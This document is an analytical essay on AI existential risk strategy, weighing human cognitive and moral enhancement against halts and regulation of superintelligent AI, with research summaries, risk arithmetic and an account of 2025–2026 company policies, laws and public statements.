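| 10 years of safety work, 50-year halt, nobody enhanced | year 10 | year 55 | safety, by 45 years |
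| 100 years of safety work, 50-year halt, nobody enhanced | year 100 | year 55 | capability, by 45 years |
| The same, but enhanced people do both kinds of work five times as fast | year 44 | year 51 | safety, by 7 years |
| The same, but they only double the speed of safety work | year 65 | year 51 | capability, by 14 years |
| Both five times as fast, but the halt lasts 40 years | year 44 | year 41 | capability, by 3 years |
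| Both five times as fast, but a tenth of capability work continues during a 50-year halt | year 44 | year 34 | capability, by 10 years |

If alignment needs only 10 more years of work, a long halt is enough without enhancement. If it needs a century of work, enhancement can help solve it in time, but only if the halt continues well after the enhanced researchers arrive and those researchers are nearly as useful for safety as for capability.

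The last row shows why Blue research matters. Working at a tenth of the old pace, researchers finish 3 of the 5 years of capability work before year 30, and enhanced people finish the other 2 in four years. A halt that closed every data center but let theorists keep working could therefore fail soon after the enhanced researchers arrived.

The plan's hardest political step also comes first. Unenhanced people would have to agree on the halt and enforce it for decades before anyone smarter could help them.

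### Eleven million clever people

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* offered a simple reason for doubt. About 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Ten years ago they might not have heard of the problem, but that excuse no longer works. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic judgment, and that enhancement might create harder problems without making people better at choosing which ones to solve. (Others in the thread thought 11 million was too high, but the argument works just as well with one million.)

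Almost nobody of any ability works on AI risk, so intelligence could still have an effect even if few very intelligent people work on it. The 2025 count found about 1,100 people in AI safety and related policy. If half of them have IQs above 145, people at that level are several hundred times as likely as everyone else to work on the problem.

The commenter's worry still applies in a different form, because very clever people are also far more likely than others to do capability research. Only about 2 percent of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. If enhanced researchers divided their work in the same way, they would write about 49 papers on other AI topics for every one on safety.

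Tsvi said he was still thinking the question through. He guessed that he would still value enhancement highly, along with good parenting, influencing traits other than intelligence, and the culture in which enhanced children would grow up. In his first essay he had argued that if society steers clever people into dangerous work, then fixing society also needs more brainpower. That may be true in the long run, but the first enhanced generation would have to choose careers before anyone had fixed society.

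### Intelligence and cooperation

An AI race might be less dangerous if the people running it were better at cooperating. There is good experimental evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate under some conditions. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students an intelligence test and, without telling them why, sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Pairs within each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50.

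Cheating therefore gained 2 points immediately but risked losing 23 in every later round. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent. Low scorers were more likely to cheat just after both players had cooperated. The researchers attributed this to losing sight of a plan when a small immediate gain was available. In games where cheating brought no immediate gain, the two groups ended up doing about equally well.

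When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of high scorers. They concluded that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators." More intelligent people seem to be better at cooperating when it pays in the long run.

Smarter people might still cheat in an AI race. A company or country that believed the first superintelligence would give it a permanent lead would expect its rivals to have no later chance to punish it for cheating, and greater intelligence might only make this easier to see. Enhanced people would have the most reason to cooperate if treaties and inspections made cheating easy to detect before anyone could win.

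Cooperation may also suffer when people know who is smarter. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. People would often know who was enhanced. The experiments used small sums of money and people within the normal range of intelligence, so they are only weak evidence about negotiations between an enhanced elite and everyone else.

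### Clever people and motivated reasoning

Tsvi hopes that abler people would see the danger. That hope and Yudkowsky and Soares's plan both depend on intelligence protecting people from believing what suits them. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 Americans. Some saw made-up results from a skin cream trial. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of the users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others, though the cream looks good at first glance.

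People who were good with numbers got this right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and they did better when the right answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people who were bad with numbers and 45 among those who were good with them. Those who were good with numbers seemed to check the arithmetic mainly when they disliked the obvious answer.

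Later work has weakened the claim that ability makes political bias worse. In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand accounted for people's existing beliefs about the facts and found no evidence that political loyalty swayed more sophisticated thinkers more than it swayed others. The more sophisticated thinkers did tend to rely more on their existing beliefs. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) that the tendency to favor one's own side has very little to do with intelligence.

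An AI researcher with a large salary and a lifelong ambition to build a thinking machine has strong reasons to favor one side. These studies suggest that an enhanced researcher in that position would be about as biased as an ordinary one, and better at defending the conclusion. This pattern might change above the present human range of intelligence, which no study has tested. Still, the findings suggest that an institute of enhanced alignment researchers should choose its staff for their record of admitting mistakes as well as their intelligence.

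### Is there time?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. Later forecasts strengthen this objection. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. No strongly enhanced children would have been born by then.

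More money would shorten the wait only a little. In the discussion under his second essay, Tsvi guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. If the work began now and succeeded, and parents used the method as soon as it existed, the oldest children would turn 18 in about 2050 and could finish doctorates around 2060. A commenter expected the whole process to take about 50 years, because biologists would wait until a lightly modified generation had grown up healthy before trying larger changes.

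Tsvi still thinks there is a substantial chance of enough time, and that having enhanced researchers sooner helps even if nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. The second claim is right, but how much it helps depends on how likely there is to be enough time. If there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence is still more than 30 years away, enhanced researchers have at most a 10 percent chance of helping to align it. That could justify funding enhancement research as a hedge, but it would not make enhancement an alternative to a halt, because a halt is one of the main things that might provide the extra decades.

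So far, dedicated funding is small. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" with an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million. Even $4 million would be 2 percent of the minimum Tsvi thinks strong genetic enhancement would need. The fund invited technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the technology, and planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. It describes intelligence enhancement as a way for humans "to keep pace with AI," a hope that Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

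## The case for moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement

Cognitive enhancement would speed up every kind of science, including the kinds that lead to weapons. In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this makes cognitive enhancement too dangerous without accompanying moral enhancement, which is any intervention meant to make people more altruistic or just. Parents and teachers have always attempted moral enhancement, but Persson and Savulescu doubt that upbringing and education can improve people fast enough. They want researchers to look for biological methods too, such as drugs or genetic changes.

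The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument in five steps, which amount to this:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. Science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly lets small groups or even individuals harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as the world's, some people will want to do this unless moral enhancement is extensive.
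4. Nobody can yet provide moral enhancement on that scale, or is likely to soon.
5. Until someone can, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem.

The conclusion is weaker than it first appears, because progress that is worse in one respect could still be better overall. Persson and Savulescu wrote that they had not tried to determine whether it is. But they also wrote that eliminating the danger would take a moral enhancement that "extends to all of us," which is a very demanding condition.

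### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu point out in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a human life to a house of cards, which can collapse if one card is removed and stays up only if nearly all the cards stay in place.

Harris finds the claim implausible. Persson and Savulescu cite the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, and say that hardly anyone could save 32 lives as quickly. Harris responds with the example of a passenger who overpowered a bomber in 2009 on a flight carrying 290 people. He adds that vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed at least 300 million people in the 20th century.

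Persson and Savulescu reply that the passenger could save those lives only because a bomber happened to be on his plane. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year program that had to reach every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus at major airports could start an epidemic much faster. Stopping one attacker also doesn't protect anyone from the next, and a single successful attack could cause what Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm, making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

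They are right about what one person can do on an ordinary day. But an attacker usually faces many doctors, inspectors and police officers, and science helps these defenders too. For any particular weapon, what matters is whether new knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. Vaccines gave defenders the advantage against natural smallpox, but eighty years of research have produced no reliable defense against a large nuclear attack.

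Harris also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots. Kindness does little to prevent a careless laboratory accident, but greater intelligence might help. Persson and Savulescu have moved partway toward this view. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), they argue that the accidental effects of advanced technology will more often be harmful than helpful, because a complex system has more ways to go wrong than to go right. They add that cognitive enhancement may also be necessary to help people predict the consequences of their actions more accurately.

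### A few people in a very large population

Even if almost nobody wants to kill millions of people, a large enough group will probably include someone who does. If a share *p* of people would do it given the means, and *n* people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table uses an invented share of one in 10 million, then a share one-tenth as large.

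| People with the means | Chance if 1 in 10 million would use them | Chance if 1 in 100 million would |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 10% |
| 100 million | 99.995% | 63% |

Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. On these figures, an attempt would go from unlikely to probable as the number of people with that power rose from one million to 10 million. The calculation assumes that these people are no better or worse than average, and it counts anyone who would try, whether or not they would succeed. But if any share of people would try, a large enough group will almost certainly include at least one of them.

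The last column weakens the case for moral enhancement. A program that removed the wish to kill from nine out of ten potential attackers would be a remarkable success, but a tenfold increase in the number of people with the means would cancel the benefit. Keeping the means from nine-tenths of those people would do just as much good without changing anyone's character. Governments already try to restrict access to plutonium, but restricting access to knowledge and ordinary laboratory equipment is much harder. That difficulty is the best reason to consider changing people's motives too.

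Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that safe, effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to volunteer. They have since moved away from this position, according to Gibson's *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020). Gibson suggests a voluntary program modeled on herd immunity. If people copy bad behavior from one another, enough volunteers could reduce it even among those who refuse. This might work against corruption or gang violence, but it offers less protection against a lone attacker who isn't copying anyone.

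History gives some reason to doubt that smarter populations are more dangerous. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, and wars between countries became much rarer after the 1950s. Persson and Savulescu accept that violence has declined, but reply that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak could be catastrophic. The decline is good evidence of how people usually behave, but little evidence about the rarest and worst events, which could happen for the first time in an otherwise peaceful century.

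### Would waiting be safer?

Harris objects that delaying cognitive enhancement would lead to deaths every day, because smarter scientists might have found cures sooner. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked anyone to wait. They want cognitive enhancement to speed up research, including research into methods of moral enhancement. They do believe that technological progress has been bad overall since people gained the means to cause Ultimate Harm, as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. But they see almost no chance that people will give up this power, and think science has to help control it.

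Their answer addresses Harris's objection but raises another, from the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton. In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), she argues that biological moral enhancement needs major scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement would bring sooner. If people hold back the science, they may never get moral enhancement, but if they speed it up, they also help potential attackers.

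Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain, and thought it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone with a serious disease or a failing harvest could gain a great deal. She adds that we might need science to survive, for instance to deal with climate change.

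In their reply, *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), Persson and Savulescu accept that developing moral enhancement would first put humanity in greater danger. They defend giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe. This is a reasonable answer about the lottery, where only entering is dangerous, but it doesn't resolve Fenton's dilemma, because waiting also risks catastrophe.

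Suppose the risk of Ultimate Harm is 0.2 percent a year and will end when moral enhancement arrives. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 percent. Now suppose cognitive enhancement doubles the yearly risk but brings moral enhancement in 20 years. The total falls to 7.7 percent. If moral enhancement takes 30 years instead, the total rises to 11.3 percent. Cognitive enhancement therefore reduces the total risk only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Both factors are unknown, and if moral enhancement never works, cognitive enhancement raises the risk without helping to end it.

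### The freedom to do wrong

Harris quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." He argues that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, good behavior would no longer be a choice, and so it would not be virtuous.

Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement would not take away people's freedom, on either of two views of what freedom is. On the first, people can be free even if earlier causes fully determine what they do. Stronger sympathy is just one more cause, so someone who gets it from a drug is as free as someone born with it. On the second, people are free only if nothing fully determines their choices, in which case no drug could determine them either. On both views, an enhanced person would be like a kind person today, who could physically hurt a child but would never want to. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement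 via Direct Emotion Modulation*, concludes more modestly that Harris's objections show only that changing emotions directly is sometimes wrong.

Persson and Savulescu have also defended a much greater restriction on freedom. They imagine a God Machine, a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they concede that the machine would take away people's freedom to commit these crimes, and they don't count it as moral enhancement because it doesn't improve anyone's motives. They think saving the victims' lives would be worth the loss of freedom. Harris asks who would control such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest regular reviews by an elected assembly, though the machine would also stop the assembly's members from deciding to permit murder.

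Harris's question is at least as important for a compulsory drug. The argument about freedom assumes a treatment that makes people kinder and does nothing else. A government that chose the treatment would also decide what counted as moral, and might favor obedience over a sense of justice because obedience is more convenient.

### How much of morality is reasoning?

Harris believes that education and cognitive enhancement are the most promising forms of moral enhancement. He argues that racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which evidence can correct, and that it has declined greatly over the past century without drugs. He also doubts that drugs could weaken only the wrong emotions. A drug that reduced strong aversions might make people less racist but also less horrified by torture.

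Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right but don't do it. Someone can sincerely believe they should give more to the poor and still spend the money on themselves. Persson and Savulescu think an effective enhancement would make people feel more sympathy when they have reason to, so it would have to leave people's reasoning intact.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) later distinguished making people more motivated to be moral from making them morally better. The difference matters for the original argument because a terrorist may already be willing to die for what he considers justice, and strengthening his sense of justice without correcting his beliefs could make him more dangerous.

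Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that the two kinds of enhancement can't be separated even in principle. They describe a man named Derek who memorizes baseball statistics all day while his relationships fall apart and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but he doesn't think well because he lacks wisdom. If cognitive enhancement aims at good thinking, they argue, it must aim at wisdom, which most philosophers consider incompatible with wickedness. Moral enhancement, in turn, must improve thinking, because emotions involve judgments. Someone can't feel grateful, for example, without believing that another person has done them a favor.

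The point about emotions is convincing and largely consistent with Persson and Savulescu's account of sympathy. The point about wisdom is less useful for safety. Carter and Gordon may be right that improving memory alone isn't complete cognitive enhancement, but it would still help a poisoner remember the necessary chemistry. The danger comes from interventions that raise intelligence without wisdom, whether or not they count as cognitive enhancement.

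Carter and Gordon's practical advice avoids this problem. They would ask how well each intervention works, whether it makes people treat one another better or worse, and whether it raises the risk that someone will create or use destructive technology. A regulator could begin to answer those questions without deciding whether a drug is "cognitive" or "moral."

### Enhancing a few researchers first

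Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), offer a way out of Fenton's dilemma that would put cognitive enhancement to work while limiting who gets it:

1. Only researchers trying to develop moral enhancement get access to new forms of cognitive enhancement, under careful regulation.
2. Once moral enhancement is safe and effective, anyone can have it. People who also want cognitive enhancement must accept moral enhancement first.

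Nobody would have to accept either kind of enhancement, but people who wanted cognitive enhancement would have a reason to accept moral enhancement too. Gordon and Ragonese think this would avoid most of the danger without delaying the science that moral enhancement needs.

The researchers would not yet be morally enhanced. Gordon and Ragonese answer that a small group is very unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy humanity. The table supports this, since a random group of 1,000 people would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a potential mass killer. They also propose psychological profiling to exclude dangerous candidates. The profiling would be hard to check because psychologists have too few examples of the people it has to detect. But in a small program, mistakenly rejecting a few dozen harmless researchers would be tolerable.

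Ordinary dishonesty is a bigger problem. Gordon and Ragonese accept that some researchers might be corrupt, but consider this much less serious than a wish for mass destruction. However, the researchers would be developing the treatment that everyone else had to take before becoming smarter, and someone with a financial interest in it could exaggerate how well it worked. Trials by people outside the program would be essential.

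Cognitive enhancement could also spread outside the program. Gordon and Ragonese admit this, but think that doing without moral enhancement would be riskier. The likelihood of spread depends on the method. A chemist who learned a pill's formula could copy it, whereas a brain implant would still require a surgeon. Research on strengthening sympathy could also be misused, because it might reveal how to weaken sympathy, which some armies would find useful.

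Enforcing the second stage would be hard if moral enhancement came as a daily pill. People could take it until they qualified for cognitive enhancement and then stop. Preventing this would require lifelong checks, or a treatment that nobody could reverse even if it turned out to be harmful. The people Persson and Savulescu fear most would also have the strongest reasons to buy cognitive enhancement illegally.

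Even if perfectly enforced, the two-stage plan would still need restrictions on dangerous knowledge and materials. It controls who becomes smarter, but new science can make weapons easier for everyone to build. For example, a morally enhanced biologist might publish a discovery to help develop a vaccine, and a stranger of ordinary intelligence might use it to make a virus deadlier.

### What drugs do to moral behavior

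The second stage can begin only when moral enhancement works, and so far no drug comes close. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 publications and concluded that many authors overestimated what was feasible and few had discussed safety. Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote in 2012 that sufficiently precise biological methods had not been discovered and "perhaps they never will be," as quoted on an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog.

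Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, was once the leading candidate for moral enhancement. In a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, men inhaled oxytocin or a placebo and then played a game with real money. As *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* explains, an investor chose how much to send to a partner, the experimenter tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. Among investors given oxytocin, 45 percent sent the maximum, compared with 21 percent of those given the placebo.

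Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, report that six studies had failed to reproduce the result by 2015. In 2020 a team that included the original study's senior author published a large replication, with its analysis planned in advance, and concluded that it could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. Another well-known study found that oxytocin helped people read emotions in photographs of eyes, but the average score rose only from about 26 to 27 out of 36, and later attempts to reproduce the finding gave mixed results.

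Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, tried twice to replicate one of the largest effects in the field, in which oxytocin made people more willing to leave an envelope of private information unsealed. Both attempts failed, which ruled out a large effect but not a small one. *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered* (2020) found that much of the research also used samples too small to detect a small effect. Even a reliable increase in trust would be a doubtful moral improvement, since it would also make people easier to cheat.

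Other drugs have shown more interesting effects, but not clearly moral ones. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Molly Crockett and colleagues let people give up money to prevent mild electric shocks. Those who had taken citalopram, an antidepressant, gave up about 73 pence per shock to protect a stranger, compared with 44 pence among those on a placebo. But they also gave up more to protect themselves, 60 pence instead of 35. The drug seems to have made them more averse to harm in general, without making them noticeably less selfish.

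The best evidence that a drug can reduce serious wrongdoing comes from patients. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with ADHD in *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality*. Men committed 32 percent fewer crimes when they were taking ADHD medication than when they were not, and women 41 percent fewer. Comparing people with themselves rules out many differences between patients as explanations, though some may have taken their medication when their lives were going better anyway. The drugs probably helped by reducing impulsiveness, which would not stop someone who spent years planning an attack.

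### Training and teaching

Training has a better record than drugs, although some of its benefits are also doubtful. Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil combined controlled trials of meditation in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (2018). They found improvements in compassion and empathy, but not in aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only in trials where the meditation teacher was a co-author of the trial or the comparison group was waiting for its turn, which suggests that expectations produced some of the benefit.

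Teaching people moral arguments can change what they do, as Harris would expect. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned more than a thousand students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or an unrelated topic, then checked receipts from campus restaurants. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases containing it fell from 52 to 45 percent, while it stayed at 52 percent in the other group. A follow-up study found a similar drop. The effect is small and the receipts cover only a short period, but the researchers measured actual purchases instead of relying only on what students said about themselves.

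Larger changes have come from therapy for men already involved in crime. Christopher Blattman and colleagues randomly assigned 999 such men in Liberia to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both, or neither. The therapy taught participants to control their impulses and to practice living as ordinary members of society. Ten years later, robbery, drug dealing and similar behavior were about half as common among men who had received both therapy and the grant as among those who had received neither.

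Halving crime would be an enormous benefit, but on the earlier figures, halving the share of potential mass killers would only delay the danger until twice as many people had the means to kill millions. Researchers also cannot directly test whether a treatment works on people this rare. If one person in 10 million would kill millions, a random sample of 10 million people would include about one of them, and that person would probably not volunteer for a trial.

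## Proposals to delay or restrict superintelligent AI

If capability work is on course to finish before safety work, one remedy is to slow capability work down. Proposals range in strictness from only steering research money toward protective technologies to banning superintelligence worldwide and inspecting data centers.

| Approach | What triggers it | Who acts | How others can check | Main weakness |
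|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | a forecast that a technology will be dangerous | research funders and governments | nobody has to comply | It is hard to tell which research is dangerous. |
| Company thresholds | a model reaching a set level of ability | the company | mostly the company's own reports | Competitors may carry on. |
| Current AI laws | training a model with enough computing power | regulators | safety plans, incident reports and fines | The laws mostly require disclosure and precautions, not a halt. |
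| Prohibition by treaty | any training run above a set size | governments | chip tracking and inspections | The major powers have to agree, and better methods need fewer chips. |

### Putting protective technology first

In 2002 Bostrom's *Existential Risks* argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential. A ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer still prevents most of the damage if some people break it, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. He therefore wanted to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He called this differential technological development. In biology, for example, funders would back vaccines, sensors and protective gear, and delay work that could lead to weapons.

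*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for governments, charitable funders and companies. It distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as when carbon capture is added to a coal plant. A defensive technology limits the damage, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels.

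Protective technologies, unlike bans, don't need everyone's agreement. If ten laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. If ten funders each have a 20 percent chance of backing a useful vaccine, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. Sandberg uses this asymmetry in *Differential Technology Development* to argue for speeding up protection instead of relying on bans.

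Someone still has to decide which technologies are dangerous. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

AI is even harder to classify. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, along with enhanced human intelligence. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. *Differential technological development*, an early exploratory essay, used survey results to estimate the effect of faster AI progress. It found that faster progress could easily reduce the total risk of extinction, but that other plausible values for a few very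 uncertain numbers gave the opposite result.

Sandberg thinks the approach works best for technologies with direct effects and worst for general-purpose ones. It is therefore useful for decisions about narrow tools, such as better screening of DNA orders or more secure computer networks. It is less useful for choosing among kinds of AI research, because some research, such as training with human feedback, improves both safety and capability. It also doesn't limit how fast AI companies can move.

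### Promises tied to thresholds

A company can promise in advance to add safeguards, or to stop, when its models reach a certain level of ability. Anthropic was the first to publish such a promise, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The original policy set out the safeguards required at each level of ability. Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level.

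To meet the policy's requirements, Anthropic built software that blocks requests and answers that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it turned on a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promises a pause. The company kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

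Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Further evidence, including a long laboratory trial, was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and the strictest security would probably require their help.

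Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund are less critical. They had always thought a real pause unlikely, and a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass a threshold. They would rather have an honest company than one that formally keeps a promise but ignores it in practice. They also welcome Anthropic's new reports on overall risk, which are due every three to six months and cover some models the public can't use. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

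Honesty doesn't solve the problem the promise was meant to solve, because if every company will pause only when its competitors do, none will pause first. Williams and Freund point out that, by this reasoning, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

Anthropic's February policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 10 filing for investors, less than nine months after the policy change, that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that judgment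 uncertain. Both can be true because the earlier judgment concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

Under the old policy, reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards or pause. Under the February version, it commits the company to pursuing the relevant nonbinding goals in its public safety roadmap. Anthropic had argued that attaching demanding requirements to a threshold gave it a reason not to admit reaching it. The November announcement supports that argument, since the company declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, but the declaration was easy to make because it triggered so few obligations.

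Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He reads its central business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." As The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its abandoned promise to pause. By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it applies equally to every company that accepts the dangers and keeps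 racing, and a law could bind all of them at once.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Lawmakers have borrowed heavily from the companies' voluntary frameworks. The European Union, California and New York have laws for developers of the most advanced models. The laws identify those models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which is easier to measure than their ability.

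The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which is the closest any of these laws comes to a power to stop AI. But the order would not prevent the company from training a stronger model elsewhere.

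California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fullest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is small for such companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours.

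The California and New York laws make it easier to see what companies are doing, but they don't set a maximum level of risk. A company could publish a plan that permits a dangerous model, follow the plan, and still comply with the laws.

The US federal government has put less emphasis on safety. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that safety had yet to gain much support at the federal level, where the focus had shifted to competitiveness and growth.

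On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

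A court order would bind all five companies at once, so none of them would have to trust the others to stop. But it would not bind developers in China, and a judge would have to use a law written for ordinary business disputes to decide how dangerous AI is. The suit could also discourage executives from speaking honestly about the dangers, because their warnings could be read out in court.

### A ban with two conditions

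In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead.

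A 2025 call to ban superintelligent AI drew signatories who had little else in common. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted poll figures in which 64 percent of people wanted no superhuman AI until it is proved safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

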